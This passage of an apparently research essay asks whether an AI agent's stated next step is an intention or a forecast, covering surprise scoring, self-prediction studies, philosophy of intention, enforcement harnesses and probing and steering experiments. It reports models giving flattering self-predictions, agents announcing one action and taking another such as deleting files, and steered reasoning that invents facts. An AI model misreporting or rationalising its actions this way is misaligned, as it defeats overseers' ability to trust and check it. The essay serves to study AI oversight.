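Sampling does matter for individual mismatches. Suppose a model announces that it will list files, then assigns a 98 percent probability to a list command and 2 percent to a delete command. In 1,000 such steps, sampling will produce about 20 deletions. Under the intention reading, each deletion would probably have to count as a mistake in performance, even though the model's computation before the draw was the same as in the other 980 steps. The prediction reading fits these cases more naturally, because a good forecast is compatible with an occasional unlikely outcome.

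### A mismatch as a forecast error

If an announcement is a forecast, a mismatch with the agent's action is an error to correct in the forecast. Similarly, a detective who misrecords a shopper's purchases should correct his list. A developer might train the agent until its announcements match its actions, or an overseer might learn how often the announcements are wrong and trust them accordingly. Neither response accuses the agent of wrongdoing, since a mistaken forecast, such as predicting a dry afternoon when it rains, is not a lie or a broken promise.

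The drawback of this leniency is that correcting the forecast neither restores the deleted files nor shows whether deleting them was wrong. To judge that, the overseer has to check something else, such as what the user asked for.

The overseer also learns little about a forecaster from one failed forecast, as the 98 percent case shows. She has to judge announcements over many steps, which requires a score.

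### Scoring announcements by surprise

A common way to score a forecast is by its *surprise*, which depends on how much probability the forecast gave to what actually happened:

*surprise = −log₂(probability given to the action taken)*

Surprise is measured in bits. An action with a probability of 1 has 0 bits of surprise, one with a probability of 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest average score over many steps by reporting its actual probability estimates.

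A bare announcement contains no probabilities. If the overseer reads "I will list the files" as a forecast with 100 percent confidence, the first mismatch produces infinite surprise, which isn't a useful measure. She can get more useful probabilities by collecting past steps on which the agent announced a listing and counting how often it took each action next.

Suppose she does this for the build-folder agent. She also estimates what it would do next from the task and its earlier actions alone, as if she had not seen the announcement.

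| Action taken | Probability without the announcement | Surprise | Probability with the announcement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the files | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.90 | 0.15 bits |
| Open one file | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 0.07 | 3.84 bits |
| Delete the files | 0.20 | 2.32 bits | 0.02 | 5.64 bits |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 3.32 bits | 0.01 | 6.64 bits |

A deletion is mildly surprising without the announcement and much more surprising with it. If the second set of probabilities is accurate, the announcement reduces the average surprise on these steps by about 0.56 bits, from 1.14 to 0.58.

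The score rewards a forecaster for giving lower probabilities to predictions that are more likely to be wrong, and models can sometimes do this. In *SPORK*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-32B predict its next tool call just as it began to reason, so that slow tools could start early. On questions that required web searches, the model gave its predicted tool name an average probability of 0.90 when the prediction was right and 0.46 when it was wrong. A sentence such as "I will search the web" sounds equally confident in both cases. But on customer-service tasks with reasoning switched off, the probabilities were about 0.98 whether the prediction was right or wrong.

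Surprise also has nothing to do with harm, so an agent that deletes the source code as announced gets an excellent score.

### What an outsider could have predicted

The announcement's value comes only from the difference between the two forecasts in the table. Suppose the overseer had already put the listing at 90 percent before the agent wrote anything, and the announcement changed none of her estimates. The announcement would be accurate but would tell her nothing, and a mismatched action would surprise her no more than it would have without the announcement. Viewed as a prediction, an announcement is therefore worth monitoring only if it improves on what an outside forecaster already knows.

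Other models can predict an agent's next action fairly well. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) used faster models to guess the next action, and the guesses were right up to 55 percent of the time. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the past actions of a 32-billion-parameter agent. Without seeing the agent's reasoning, the small model matched the agent's next action, including the details of the call, in 64 to 75 percent of cases on four benchmarks, up from 2 to 25 percent before this training.

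Xu and colleagues also ran the agent again from the same points, with reasoning, to see how often it matched the original run. On a set of planning tasks it matched 97.3 percent of the time, so an overseer who can run a copy of the agent would learn very little from an announcement there. On telecom support tasks it matched only 65.0 percent of the time, and the small model did almost as well, at 63.7 percent. An announcement is more useful on the telecom tasks because the agent writes it during the actual run, so it may reveal what the agent will do in that run, which neither a copy nor a small model can show.

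Ji and colleagues found that agents predict their own next tool calls better than smaller models from the same family do. On search questions, one agent predicted its next call exactly in 25.3 percent of cases, against 14.7 percent for the best smaller model. On airline bookings, the figures were 37.2 and 25.4 percent. But the other models were smaller and had not been trained on this agent's record, so the gap need not come from self-knowledge. The overseer should instead train one outside forecaster with the agent's announcements and another without them, and measure how much the announcements reduce surprise at the agent's actions.

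### What models know about their own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026) carried out the most thorough test of this kind in *Strangers to Themselves*, though they tested general behaviour rather than announcements. They measured what models did, asked the models to predict it, and checked whether those predictions were better than ones made without self-knowledge.

Seven of the nine evaluations covered demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who disagrees, choosing answers that score points over answers the model believes, lying under pressure, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. The other two measured how often an airline booking agent broke company policy and how often it passed a customer to a human. The twelve model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which were each entered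 twice, with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation consisted of many conditions. In the test of whether a model gives in to disagreement, each condition was an academic subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user insisted on another. Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would give in 0 percent of the time in every subject, so its predictions did not distinguish between subjects.

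| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation; the model answers about itself | +0.04 |
| The same description; it answers about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's own past results; it answers about itself | +0.19 |
| The same results; a different model makes the prediction | +0.28 |
| The exact test items; the model answers about itself | +0.24 |
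| The exact items; it answers about capable AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact items; other models answer about themselves | +0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | +0.53 |

More information improved the model's predictions, but asking it about itself rather than about AI agents in general did not. When the model could see the exact items, the difference in scores between +0.24 and +0.28 was small enough to be chance. Its answers about itself also fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (+0.25 against +0.27).

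Blandfort and Pawar addressed several other explanations. Some behaviour is too noisy or too constant for anyone to predict, so they estimated the best possible score for each model on each evaluation and left out the cases where prediction was hopeless. They chose the wording of their questions using one set of conditions and reported results on another. They also checked whether each model had distinctive behaviour to predict. Models hardly differed in which academic subjects they found difficult, but differed a great deal in when they broke the airline's policy.

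They also ran the outside-forecaster test directly, measuring how much a model's self-prediction added to a forecast based on other models' behavior. Self-predictions based on a description added nothing detectable. Those based on the exact items added a little (a correlation of +0.12 after controlling for the other models), mostly on demographic bias and giving in to disagreement. Even this may reflect a good reading of the items rather than self-knowledge.

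Breaking the airline's policy is probably the case of most interest to an overseer, since other models' behaviour did not help predict it (−0.09). Accurate self-prediction could have been useful here, but self-prediction with the items reached only +0.11. That figure is weak evidence either way, because it rests on seven conditions per model and the models saw only the opening of each long conversation. Larger models were not detectably better at self-prediction in the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, although the uncertainty is wide enough that a small improvement is possible.

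Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rates 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they put their own scores higher.

One reason, judging by the wording of the replies, is that models tended to answer a question about themselves with a policy, such as "I would not", and a question about a typical AI agent with an estimate. When the question was what "you" would do, 72 percent of answers were exactly zero, compared with 49 percent when only the subject changed to a typical AI agent. If these policies had governed what each model did, the gap between its two answers should have tracked the ways its behaviour differed from other models', and it did not. It therefore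 seems fair to score the policies as forecasts, even though they resemble expressions of intention.

Agents might show the same bias in their announcements by describing harmful steps as milder than they are. Blandfort and Pawar did not test this. If it happens, announcements would be least informative about harmful steps, which are the ones that matter most.

Finally, they tried to teach four models self-knowledge by training each on records of its own behaviour. The records showed how much more readily the model endorsed a behaviour when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". The models learned to predict this tendency, but the training also changed it, by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 and 0.05 in Gemma 4, on a scale where 1 is the difference between never and always. Llama's new predictions therefore partly described the model as it was before the training. A developer who trains an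 agent to announce its steps more accurately should expect the same problem and measure the agent's actions again afterwards.

### Predicting one's own words and choices

Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models about single outputs, which is closer to an announcement. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so that they couldn't write out their response and read off the result.

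In one task, the model predicted a particular word, such as the second or third, of the answer it would give to a question. The best model, Llama 3.3, was right 60.4 percent of the time. Another task used 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The model first reasoned through each dilemma ten times, which gave an average probability for each action. Naphade and colleagues then asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. They also asked for its immediate answer as a baseline.

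They scored both against the reasoned verdict with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average *extra* surprise that comes from using the wrong probabilities:

*divergence = Σ p × log₂(p / q)*

Here *p* is the true probability of each action, *q* is the forecast, and the sum runs over both actions. Suppose the model chooses action A with a probability of 0.8 after reasoning. A prediction of 0.6 then has a divergence of 0.13 bits, and an immediate answer of 0.3 has a divergence of 0.77 bits. GPT-5.2's predictions were on average much closer to its reasoned verdicts than its immediate answers were, so the model could to some extent predict the outcome of its reasoning.

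In two other tasks, models worked backward from their own text. In one, they picked which of several similar prompts had produced it. In the other, they guessed a secret word from clues they had written. Nearly every model scored above 90 percent on the clue task, so it does little to distinguish them.

Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2 percent of the time). Naphade and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a simpler explanation in a review of similar experiments. Models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most.

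Other results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models on the same data about the first model, and the second predicted the first's behavior as well as the first did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. The original explanations were more useful for predicting the models' behavior, even when the replacements came from stronger models.

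An overseer may not need to settle this dispute. Even if self-prediction works only because a model resembles itself, the agent can still predict its own actions better than any other model she has. The agent loses this advantage once she can run a copy of it as an outside forecaster.

### From hypothetical behaviour to the next act

These experiments are about what a model would do in some situation, or about output it hasn't begun. An announcement comes in the middle of a task, often just before the action and sometimes after a lot of reasoning. The weak correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found therefore don't measure how accurate announcements are.

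They trained Llama 3.3 to predict features of its next response to a single prompt, and its accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent. Its ability to predict its general behaviour from a description hardly changed (from +0.18 to +0.19). They hypothesize that a model's computation on a prompt already contains information about the coming response, but that no single computation contains how often the model does something across many situations. Announcing the next tool call is much more like predicting a single response than predicting general behaviour.

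It matters just as much whether the agent writes its announcement before or after it reasons. When Bai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B predict its next call before reasoning, the model got the exact details right 7.6 percent of the time on the web-search questions. The figure rose to 61.0 percent with 80 percent of the reasoning done, and to 97.5 percent at the end.

An announcement made late in the agent's reasoning is accurate largely because the agent has by then worked out what to do. An overseer who can read that reasoning could probably predict the call nearly as well without the announcement, which may therefore add almost nothing. But many overseers see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and for them the announcement may be the best available evidence of what the agent is about to do.

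## Announcements that are both, or that the system makes binding

When an agent works out what to do and then announces it, the announcement is a good forecast and also looks like a decision. Some philosophers think people's intentions are always both. On their view, intending to list the files at least partly means believing that you will list them, so an announcement can be both an intention and a prediction. An engineer can also avoid having to decide which it is by building a harness that holds the agent to whatever it announces.

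### Intention as a kind of belief

*Cognitivism* about intention is the view that intending involves believing. Paul Grice argued for it in "Intention and Uncertainty" (1971) with an imaginary conversation, which *Why Cognitivism?* (Levy, 2018) reproduces. A man says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. His friend tells him he will enjoy it, and the man replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by evening. The friend objects that the man should have said he intended to go *if he is not in prison*. An unqualified "I intend to go" suggests that the speaker has no real doubt about going.

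Grice also noted that beliefs about the future normally need evidence, but people don't decide to go to a concert because of evidence that they will go. If a decision could create the belief by itself, that would be "licensed wishful thinking", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grice's solution was that people infer what they will do from the state of their own will and what they know of their abilities. An agent would first be set on listing the files and would then conclude that it was going to list them. On this account, the belief doesn't help cause the listing.

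David Velleman gave the belief a larger role. In *Practical Reflection* (1989) he defined intentions as "self-fulfilling expectations", which help to make themselves true. He added that such an expectation must be motivated by a desire for it to come true, and must represent itself as an expectation of this kind. It helps to make itself true because people want to know what they are doing. Velleman explains in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* that they get this knowledge mainly by knowing what they are about to do. Someone who expects to walk into the kitchen will know what she is doing if she goes there, but not if she ends up in the garage, so her expectation gives her a motive to go to the kitchen.

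Velleman answers the charge of wishful thinking by saying that the belief acquires its evidence as soon as it exists, because the person knows what she expects and knows that she tends to do what she expects. As Holton describes in *Free Will XV*, this has the odd consequence that someone can affirm either of two incompatible statements and be right. A walker at a fork who says "I'm going left" will be right, but she would also have been right if she had said "I'm going right".

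The requirement about desire rules out cases like one in Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*. An insomniac believes he won't fall asleep, and he knows that this belief keeps him awake. His belief is self-fulfilling, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. He would probably count as intending it if he held the belief because he *wanted* to stay awake.

Michael Bratman objected that a general desire to confirm one's expectations would give someone who expects to trip over a step a motive to trip. Kieran Setiya avoids this problem by dropping the general desire and defining an intention as a belief about what one is doing or will do that can itself guide and motivate action through practical thought. The expectation of tripping can't do that. Setiya also answers Grice differently, arguing that people may form such a belief without prior evidence when they know *how* to do the thing. But Setiya's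 definition takes the belief's motivating power for granted, whereas Velleman at least tried to explain where it comes from.

### Where the error lies

The main objection to all these views comes from Anscombe's shopper, whose mistake was in what he bought. If his intention to buy butter were a belief, it seems that he could correct the mistake just by changing the belief. Clark makes a related point in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*. If you end up sleeping in the attic, your thought that you would sleep in the parlour was false, but nobody would call an intention to sleep in the parlour false.

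*Intending is Believing* (Marušić and Schwenkler, 2018) defends the strongest form of cognitivism, on which an intention is a belief that rests on reasons for acting. It borrows Velleman's distinction between accepting something so as to *reflect* the truth and accepting it so as to *create* the truth. Both kinds of belief can turn out false, but when the second kind does, the fault is in the action, because the person was supposed to make the belief true. The paper points out that Anscombe herself allowed that what the speaker says in such a case is not true. Schwenkler's *Intention as Belief* adds that although "false intention" sounds wrong, people say that someone was mistaken in thinking she would sleep in the parlour, and anyone she had told could complain that what she said was false.

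This reply seems good enough. If an agent says "I will list the files" and then deletes them, the developer can complain both that it told her something false and that it deleted her files. A cognitivist can accept both complaints.

Marušić and Schwenkler are less convincing about people who doubt that they will succeed. A basketball player can intend to make a free throw while knowing that he might miss. They reply that he intends and believes only that he will make it if he doesn't shoot it wrongly. But then a bad shot doesn't make his belief false. By the same reasoning, an agent's "I will list the files" would mean "I will list the files unless I issue the wrong command". That would be true even if the agent deleted them by mistake, so the announcement would be of little use to an overseer.

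Clark accepts that intending requires a belief but denies that the belief is enough. Clark's example, taken from the philosopher Sarah Paul, is Anna Karenina, who decides to end her love affair. She believes that she will end it, but her passion is so strong that she was never going to. Clark thinks she has the belief but not the intention. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that she doesn't fully believe it either, since she wouldn't say so to her lover or make plans around it. Whoever is right, the case adds to the four explanations of a mismatch. Unlike an insincere agent, which has decided on deletion and hides it, an agent like Anna announces a listing in good faith, although nothing in it was ever going to produce one.

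Levy argues that supporters of cognitivism have given no good reason to believe it, though he doesn't try to refute it. They rely heavily on the fact that "I am going to do it" expresses both intention and belief, but the same words can express a hope, as when an unprepared student says "I'm going to pass". Levy suggests that an expression of intention may voice a state of mind without asserting anything, much as a groan voices pain. Even if it is an assertion, the listener may only *infer* that the speaker believes it. Levy tests this with a speaker who states an intention and then casts doubt on the belief. "I intend to scale this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" sounds acceptable. If intending required believing, it should sound as absurd as "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining".

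Levy also doubts that people know their future actions in the special way that they may know their present ones. A man who absent-mindedly reaches for a chamomile teabag can still be making breakfast tea, because he can notice the slip and swap the bag. That doesn't help with an action he hasn't begun, since he might forget it or change his mind first. Levy allows that this is sometimes only a remote possibility. Someone walking to the cafeteria for soup can know that she will have soup, but someone who plans to visit a certain café on her next trip to Paris probably can't know that she will. An agent's announcement in the same message as its tool call is more like the soup example, while its announcement of the eighth step of a plan is more like the café example.

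Levy's criticisms cast doubt on cognitivism as a theory of human intention. They matter less for AI agents, because a theory that is wrong about people could still be roughly right about a machine.

### Words that help to make themselves true

Velleman's theory concerns a belief, which a person may never put into words. An agent's announcement can play part of that belief's role because it is part of the input to the tool call. An announcement that began as a forecast can then help cause the action it forecasts.

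An overseer can estimate how much of an announcement's accuracy comes from its own effect on the action. In the earlier example, she gave a file listing a 50 percent chance without the announcement and a 90 percent chance with it. Suppose she returns to the steps where the agent announced a listing, removes the announcement from the record, and makes the model call a tool without writing anything first. If the agent still lists the files 75 percent of the time, then 25 points of the 40-point rise reflect what it was already inclined to do at those steps, and the announcement added the other 15.

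Neither simple reading predicts those 15 points. If an announcement only reports a decision or only forecasts an action, removing it should not change what the agent does. The self-fulfilling view predicts that removing the announcement weakens the tendency, and that substituting a different one could produce a different action that matches the new announcement just as well. On that view, a good record of matches would be weak evidence of self-knowledge, since the agent might have matched whatever it had announced. An overseer who makes an agent announce its steps would also be changing what the agent does, and possibly making it more predictable.

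The comparison with Velleman's account fails on motive. So far, the agent's words make an outcome more likely, much as the insomniac's belief does, but nothing shows that the agent *wants* them to be true. Bratman's objection may even correctly describe a language model. If an agent writes "I will probably mistype the folder's name", that sentence becomes part of its input and could well make a typing error more likely.

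One test would be to compare how much "I will list the files" raises the chance of a listing with how much "I will probably mistype the name" raises the chance of a mistake. Similar effects would suggest that the model is just continuing its text. If the agent listed the files after the first sentence but took extra care after the second, its announcements would play something like the role that Setiya gives to intentions. Watching whether the agent retries a failed list command would be less informative, because a model that was just continuing its text would probably retry too.

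Marušić and Schwenkler's account suggests another test. Someone who merely predicts that she will finish a race should lower her estimate when she learns how hard the course is, whereas someone who has decided to finish may sensibly respond by training harder. An overseer could tell the agent that, on similar tasks, it has said it would list files and then deleted them three times in ten. An agent that was only predicting its actions would hedge its next announcement, while one whose announcement was a practical belief would keep the announcement and check its command before running it. The result would need careful interpretation, because reading about past deletions might itself prompt the agent to delete files again.

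### What happens when a model states its intent first

*SWI* ("Speaking with Intent"), by Yin, Hwang and Carenini (2025), provides some early evidence about the effect of stating an intent. They prompted Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to state its intent inside tags before every sentence and to make each statement explain the sentence that followed. They then compared its answers with those it gave without this instruction.

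| Task | Without stated intent | With stated intent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average percent correct) | 51.74 | 55.08 |
| Multiple-choice questions (average percent correct) | 51.57 | 61.65 |
| Summaries (average overlap with a reference summary, percent) | 17.11 | 19.03 |

The statements evidently changed what the model wrote next, mostly for the better. It is much less clear that they helped because they stated *intent*. A rival prompt, which told the model to analyse the intent of the question, find relevant information and reason step by step, scored slightly higher in mathematics, at 55.50. On competition problems, stated intent led to about three more correct answers out of 100, an advantage that Yin and colleagues take as a sign of promise.

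Human raters also judged how well the analysis fitted the stated intents, on a scale from 1 to 3. The average was about 2.9 for mathematics, but only 2.37 for a set of varied reasoning questions. These scores give some support to the idea that models follow their own announcements, but the prompt had asked for this fit. The experiment also didn't involve tool calls. The model only had to write text that matched its stated intent, which is easier than choosing a command that does what it said. Yin and colleagues also didn't swap one intent for another, so we can't tell from their results whether the stated intent influenced the analysis or the model would have followed the same plan anyway.

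### Making the announcement binding

Velleman asked why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he had no view about whether he would be there. Levy answered that people plan on it because Velleman *told* them he would be there, whatever he privately believes. An engineer can go further and disregard any belief or intention behind the announcement.

A harness can treat an announcement as an *undertaking*, a commitment to which others may hold the agent. Similarly, a raised paddle at an auction counts as a bid whether the bidder had decided to buy the painting or was only guessing that she would win it. When the agent writes "I will list the files in the build folder", the harness turns the sentence into permission to list that folder. It will run a list command, but it will refuse a delete command and return an error, after which the agent can list the files or make a new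 announcement. EPISTEME's stricter mode already does part of this with declared types of command, and Soteria does part of it with verified plans.

A mismatch is then a *breach*, an attempt to act outside the undertaking, whether the agent slipped, changed its mind, lied or sampled an unlikely token. The overseer doesn't have to decide whether the model has intentions, so Keshet's arguments that it has no commitments don't rule this out. The operator who built the harness can be responsible for the undertaking, much as a shop is responsible for the prices on its website.

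The developer mainly gains protection. A comparison monitor that only raises alarms might alert her after her files have been deleted, whereas this harness prevents the deletion. She can also rely on an announcement in a way that neither simple reading allows, because once the agent says "I will list the files", the harness blocks any other action that it detects until the agent gives fresh notice. Unannounced tool calls also lose their exemption, since nothing permits them.

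A harness can stop the agent from deleting the files, but it can't make the agent list them. It can also misclassify a call whose wording hides its effect, such as the faulty "show_build" script. One remedy is to enforce the commitment on the files themselves, by making the folder read-only while any announced listing runs. An agent can still do what it announced and cause harm, so the overseer also has to check announcements against the user's request.

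Unlike the simple readings, this position leads to predictions about the whole system. To the extent that the harness can enforce its rule, executed mismatches should disappear even if the operator replaces the model with a far less reliable one. Evidence about the agent then comes from the refused calls, and what the agent does next can help explain them. An agent that issued the delete command by mistake should go on to list the files, whereas one that had changed its mind should announce a deletion. However, an error message that names the permitted action strongly prompts the agent to take it, so an overseer who wants to learn from refusals should keep the message neutral.

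### When circumstances change

The main drawback appears when an agent learns something after making its announcement, like the agent that finds the developer's handwritten report in the folder it was about to delete. The agent doesn't have to go ahead, because an undertaking permits the deletion without requiring it, but it can't copy the report somewhere safe until it makes a new announcement. That delay does no harm here. A similar delay could do great harm if the agent had announced a backup that began to overwrite good files, because the call to stop the backup also falls outside the undertaking. A sensible harness would therefore always let an agent stop something it has started.

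The effect of a binding announcement depends largely on how easily the agent can revise it. If the harness accepts every revision, an agent that announced it would list files, and was blocked when it tried to delete them, can simply announce the deletion and try again. The developer then gets accurate notice of the deletion but little else. If a person must approve every revision, an agent with good reason to change course on 5 percent of its steps would interrupt that person 10 times in a 200-step task. As a compromise, the harness can accept revisions that lower the stakes, such as listing a folder instead of deleting it, and require approval for those that raise them. It could also be stricter about revisions when no tool result has arrived since the announcement.

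Undertakings can also allow for surprises in advance. Marušić and Schwenkler, following the philosopher Luca Ferrero, distinguish two kinds of condition that people usually leave unstated when they express an intention. *Preconditions* have to hold for the action to be possible at all. *Restrictive conditions* mark the circumstances in which the person would still choose to do it. Written out in full, an agent's undertaking might be:

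*[provided that the build folder exists] delete it, if the build program can recreate every file in it*

The agent would then not have to act if the folder were missing, and it would lose its permission to delete because of the handwritten report. The harness could check both conditions just before running the command, if it had a list of the files that the build program produces.

No agent will think of every condition, and the further ahead it commits itself, the more it will miss. It could allow for unexpected conditions by announcing something broad, such as "I will tidy the folder", but that would permit the deletion that the developer wanted the harness to prevent. Binding the agent to one step at a time avoids much of this problem. Yin and colleagues' results weakly support short steps, although they did not concern enforcement. When a prompt made the model plan its whole solution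 in advance, it scored 49.45 percent in mathematics, lower than with no special instruction, whereas stating an intent before each sentence helped.

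## Does the announced decision guide the action?

A harness that blocks an unannounced deletion protects the developer's files, but it doesn't show what caused the model to emit the delete command. On the intention reading, "I will list the files" expresses a decision, and that decision should also produce the list command. On the prediction reading, something else had already determined the command, so the sentence is at best an accurate report of what was coming and at worst a rationalisation, a plausible story about an action that had other causes.

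Most of the relevant experiments study the reasoning a model writes before it acts, rather than a short announcement of its decision. Their results apply only partly to announcements, because a page of reasoning can influence an action in more ways than one sentence can.

### Probes, steering and transplants

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. For example, to test whether a model has settled on calling a tool by the end of the user's request, they record the activations at that point in many runs, label each run by whether a tool call followed, and fit one weight per number. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of a tool call. Researchers then test the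 probe on runs they didn't use to fit it. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a random run with a tool call above a random run without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

If a probe predicts the coming action well, the activations contain information about that action, but the model may not use that information. For example, if requests with the word "tidy" usually end in a deletion, a probe could predict the deletion just by detecting the word.

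*Activation steering* tests whether a pattern in the activations affects behaviour. Researchers average the activations over runs with a tool call, do the same for runs without one, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction *v*, which they add to the model's activations *h* while it runs:

*h′ = h + αv*

*α* sets how strongly the model is pushed toward tool calls, and a negative *α* pushes it away from them. If the model now calls a tool where it previously didn't, and a random direction of the same size doesn't have this effect, then *v* has some effect on whether the model calls tools.

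A *transplant* changes the text without editing the activations directly. *Thought Branches* (2025) gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least ten percentage points. It then moved parts of the reasoning written with the hint into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. Because the hint was gone, any remaining bias towards the hinted answer had to come through the transplanted words. With the build-folder agent, a researcher could take reasoning from a run that ended in a listing and insert it into one that was heading for a deletion.

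### Decisions that a probe finds before any reasoning

The best-known evidence for early decisions comes from *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which tested two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL. In both sets, the model has to work out whether any of the available tools fits. A probe applied before the first word of reasoning predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dropped at about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning and recovered by the end. The probe's predictions at the start and end of the reasoning matched more than 80 percent of the time.

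Some of this success may have little to do with decisions. Some requests come with no suitable tool, and anyone reading such a request could guess that a sensible model wouldn't call a tool.

Steering gives stronger evidence. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a direction from the activations before reasoning and report that it flipped the model's action in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and test. These are the results at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on, for 100 examples in each case:

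| Model and test | Tool calls that steering prevented | Tool calls that steering induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. On When2Call, they agreed on 58 cases in which steering had induced a tool call in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of them, the steered reasoning mainly supported the call with invented facts,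 default values or user wishes, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. When steering prevented a call, the most common change was longer hesitation, so the evidence of rationalisation comes mostly from induced calls.

These flips don't show that the model had made its choice before it began to reason. Although the steering direction came from activations before the reasoning, Esakkiraja and colleagues kept adding it throughout the reply, up to and including the call. On When2Call, the same steering induced calls in 62 percent of examples when Qwen3-4B reasoned and 29 percent when it didn't. One explanation is that the reasoning carried the effect of the steering through to the action, which would mean the reasoning wasn't just decoration. Another is that a longer reply gave the steering more tokens to act on.

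Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found pairs of programming requests in which replacing a verb such as "write" with one such as "discuss" changed whether Qwen3-8B called a tool. They computed a steering direction from these pairs and applied it once, at the last token of the prompt. Adding it produced a tool call on every held-out "discuss" request, and subtracting it prevented the call on every "write" request. In long customer-support records with many tools, the same direction prevented 36.7 percent of calls and induced calls on 70.0 percent of turns that would otherwise have been text, while a random direction changed at most 1.5 percent.

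This is good evidence that a state at the end of the prompt can control an action. However, Gong and colleagues ran their main tests with reasoning switched off, so the model wrote nothing between the request and the call. Those tests therefore can't show whether a stated decision guides the action.

The build-folder example also shows a gap in all of this work. Listing the files and deleting them are both tool calls, so a probe for "is about to call a tool" would give the same answer for either and miss the mismatch that worries the developer.

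### Knowing that a tool is needed and calling it

An announcement might express something real inside the model and still not control the action. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for this split in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They had four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, answer each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model on a question if it answered wrong even once. Then they offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. The models' tool use didn't match their needs on 26.5 to 54.0 percent of the arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of the factual questions. Qwen3-8B mostly used the calculator when it didn't need to, whereas Llama-3.2-3B needed the calculator but didn't use it on 39.0 percent of problems.

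Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether a tool was necessary and another to detect whether the model would call one. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the need for a tool drove the call, the two directions should be similar. They were close to perpendicular in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its first output. In most cases where the model's action did not match the need, the first probe had classified the need correctly. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing.

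"Knowing" may be too strong a word. Cheng and colleagues trained the first probe on the models' actual success rates, and it worked better on arithmetic, where hard problems tend to look hard. The probe could have detected long sums without the model treating them as a reason to use a calculator. The method also partly explains why most of the errors are attributed to the second step, because a probe fitted to the actual success rates will usually agree with them. The information is certainly present and usable, though. When they forced Qwen3-8B to follow the first probe's output, its mismatches on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent.

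Suppose an agent writes "I should check this sum with the calculator" and then answers from memory. If Cheng and colleagues are right, the sentence could express a correct internal assessment that has little influence on whether the agent calls the calculator. Their experiment didn't collect announcements, so it doesn't show whether agents write such sentences in these cases.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that reasoning narrows a similar gap. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, moved through a small grid with walls, a locked door and a key. The researchers used probes to estimate where the agent believed it was, inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, and calculated how much value it lost by not making the best move according to those beliefs and values. This loss averaged 0.467 when the agent had to move before reasoning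 and 0.268 after reasoning. The first figure is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 29.2 percent of new moves before reasoning, barely better than guessing among four directions. In three cases the researchers examined closely, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

### Decisions that form while the model reasons

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, found no sign of an early decision in a model that reasoned. They used Qwen3-8B, which can run with or without reasoning. The model had to follow a conversation among several people and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They compared each probe with a classifier that saw only the text of the conversation, to guard against probes that merely pick up on telling words.

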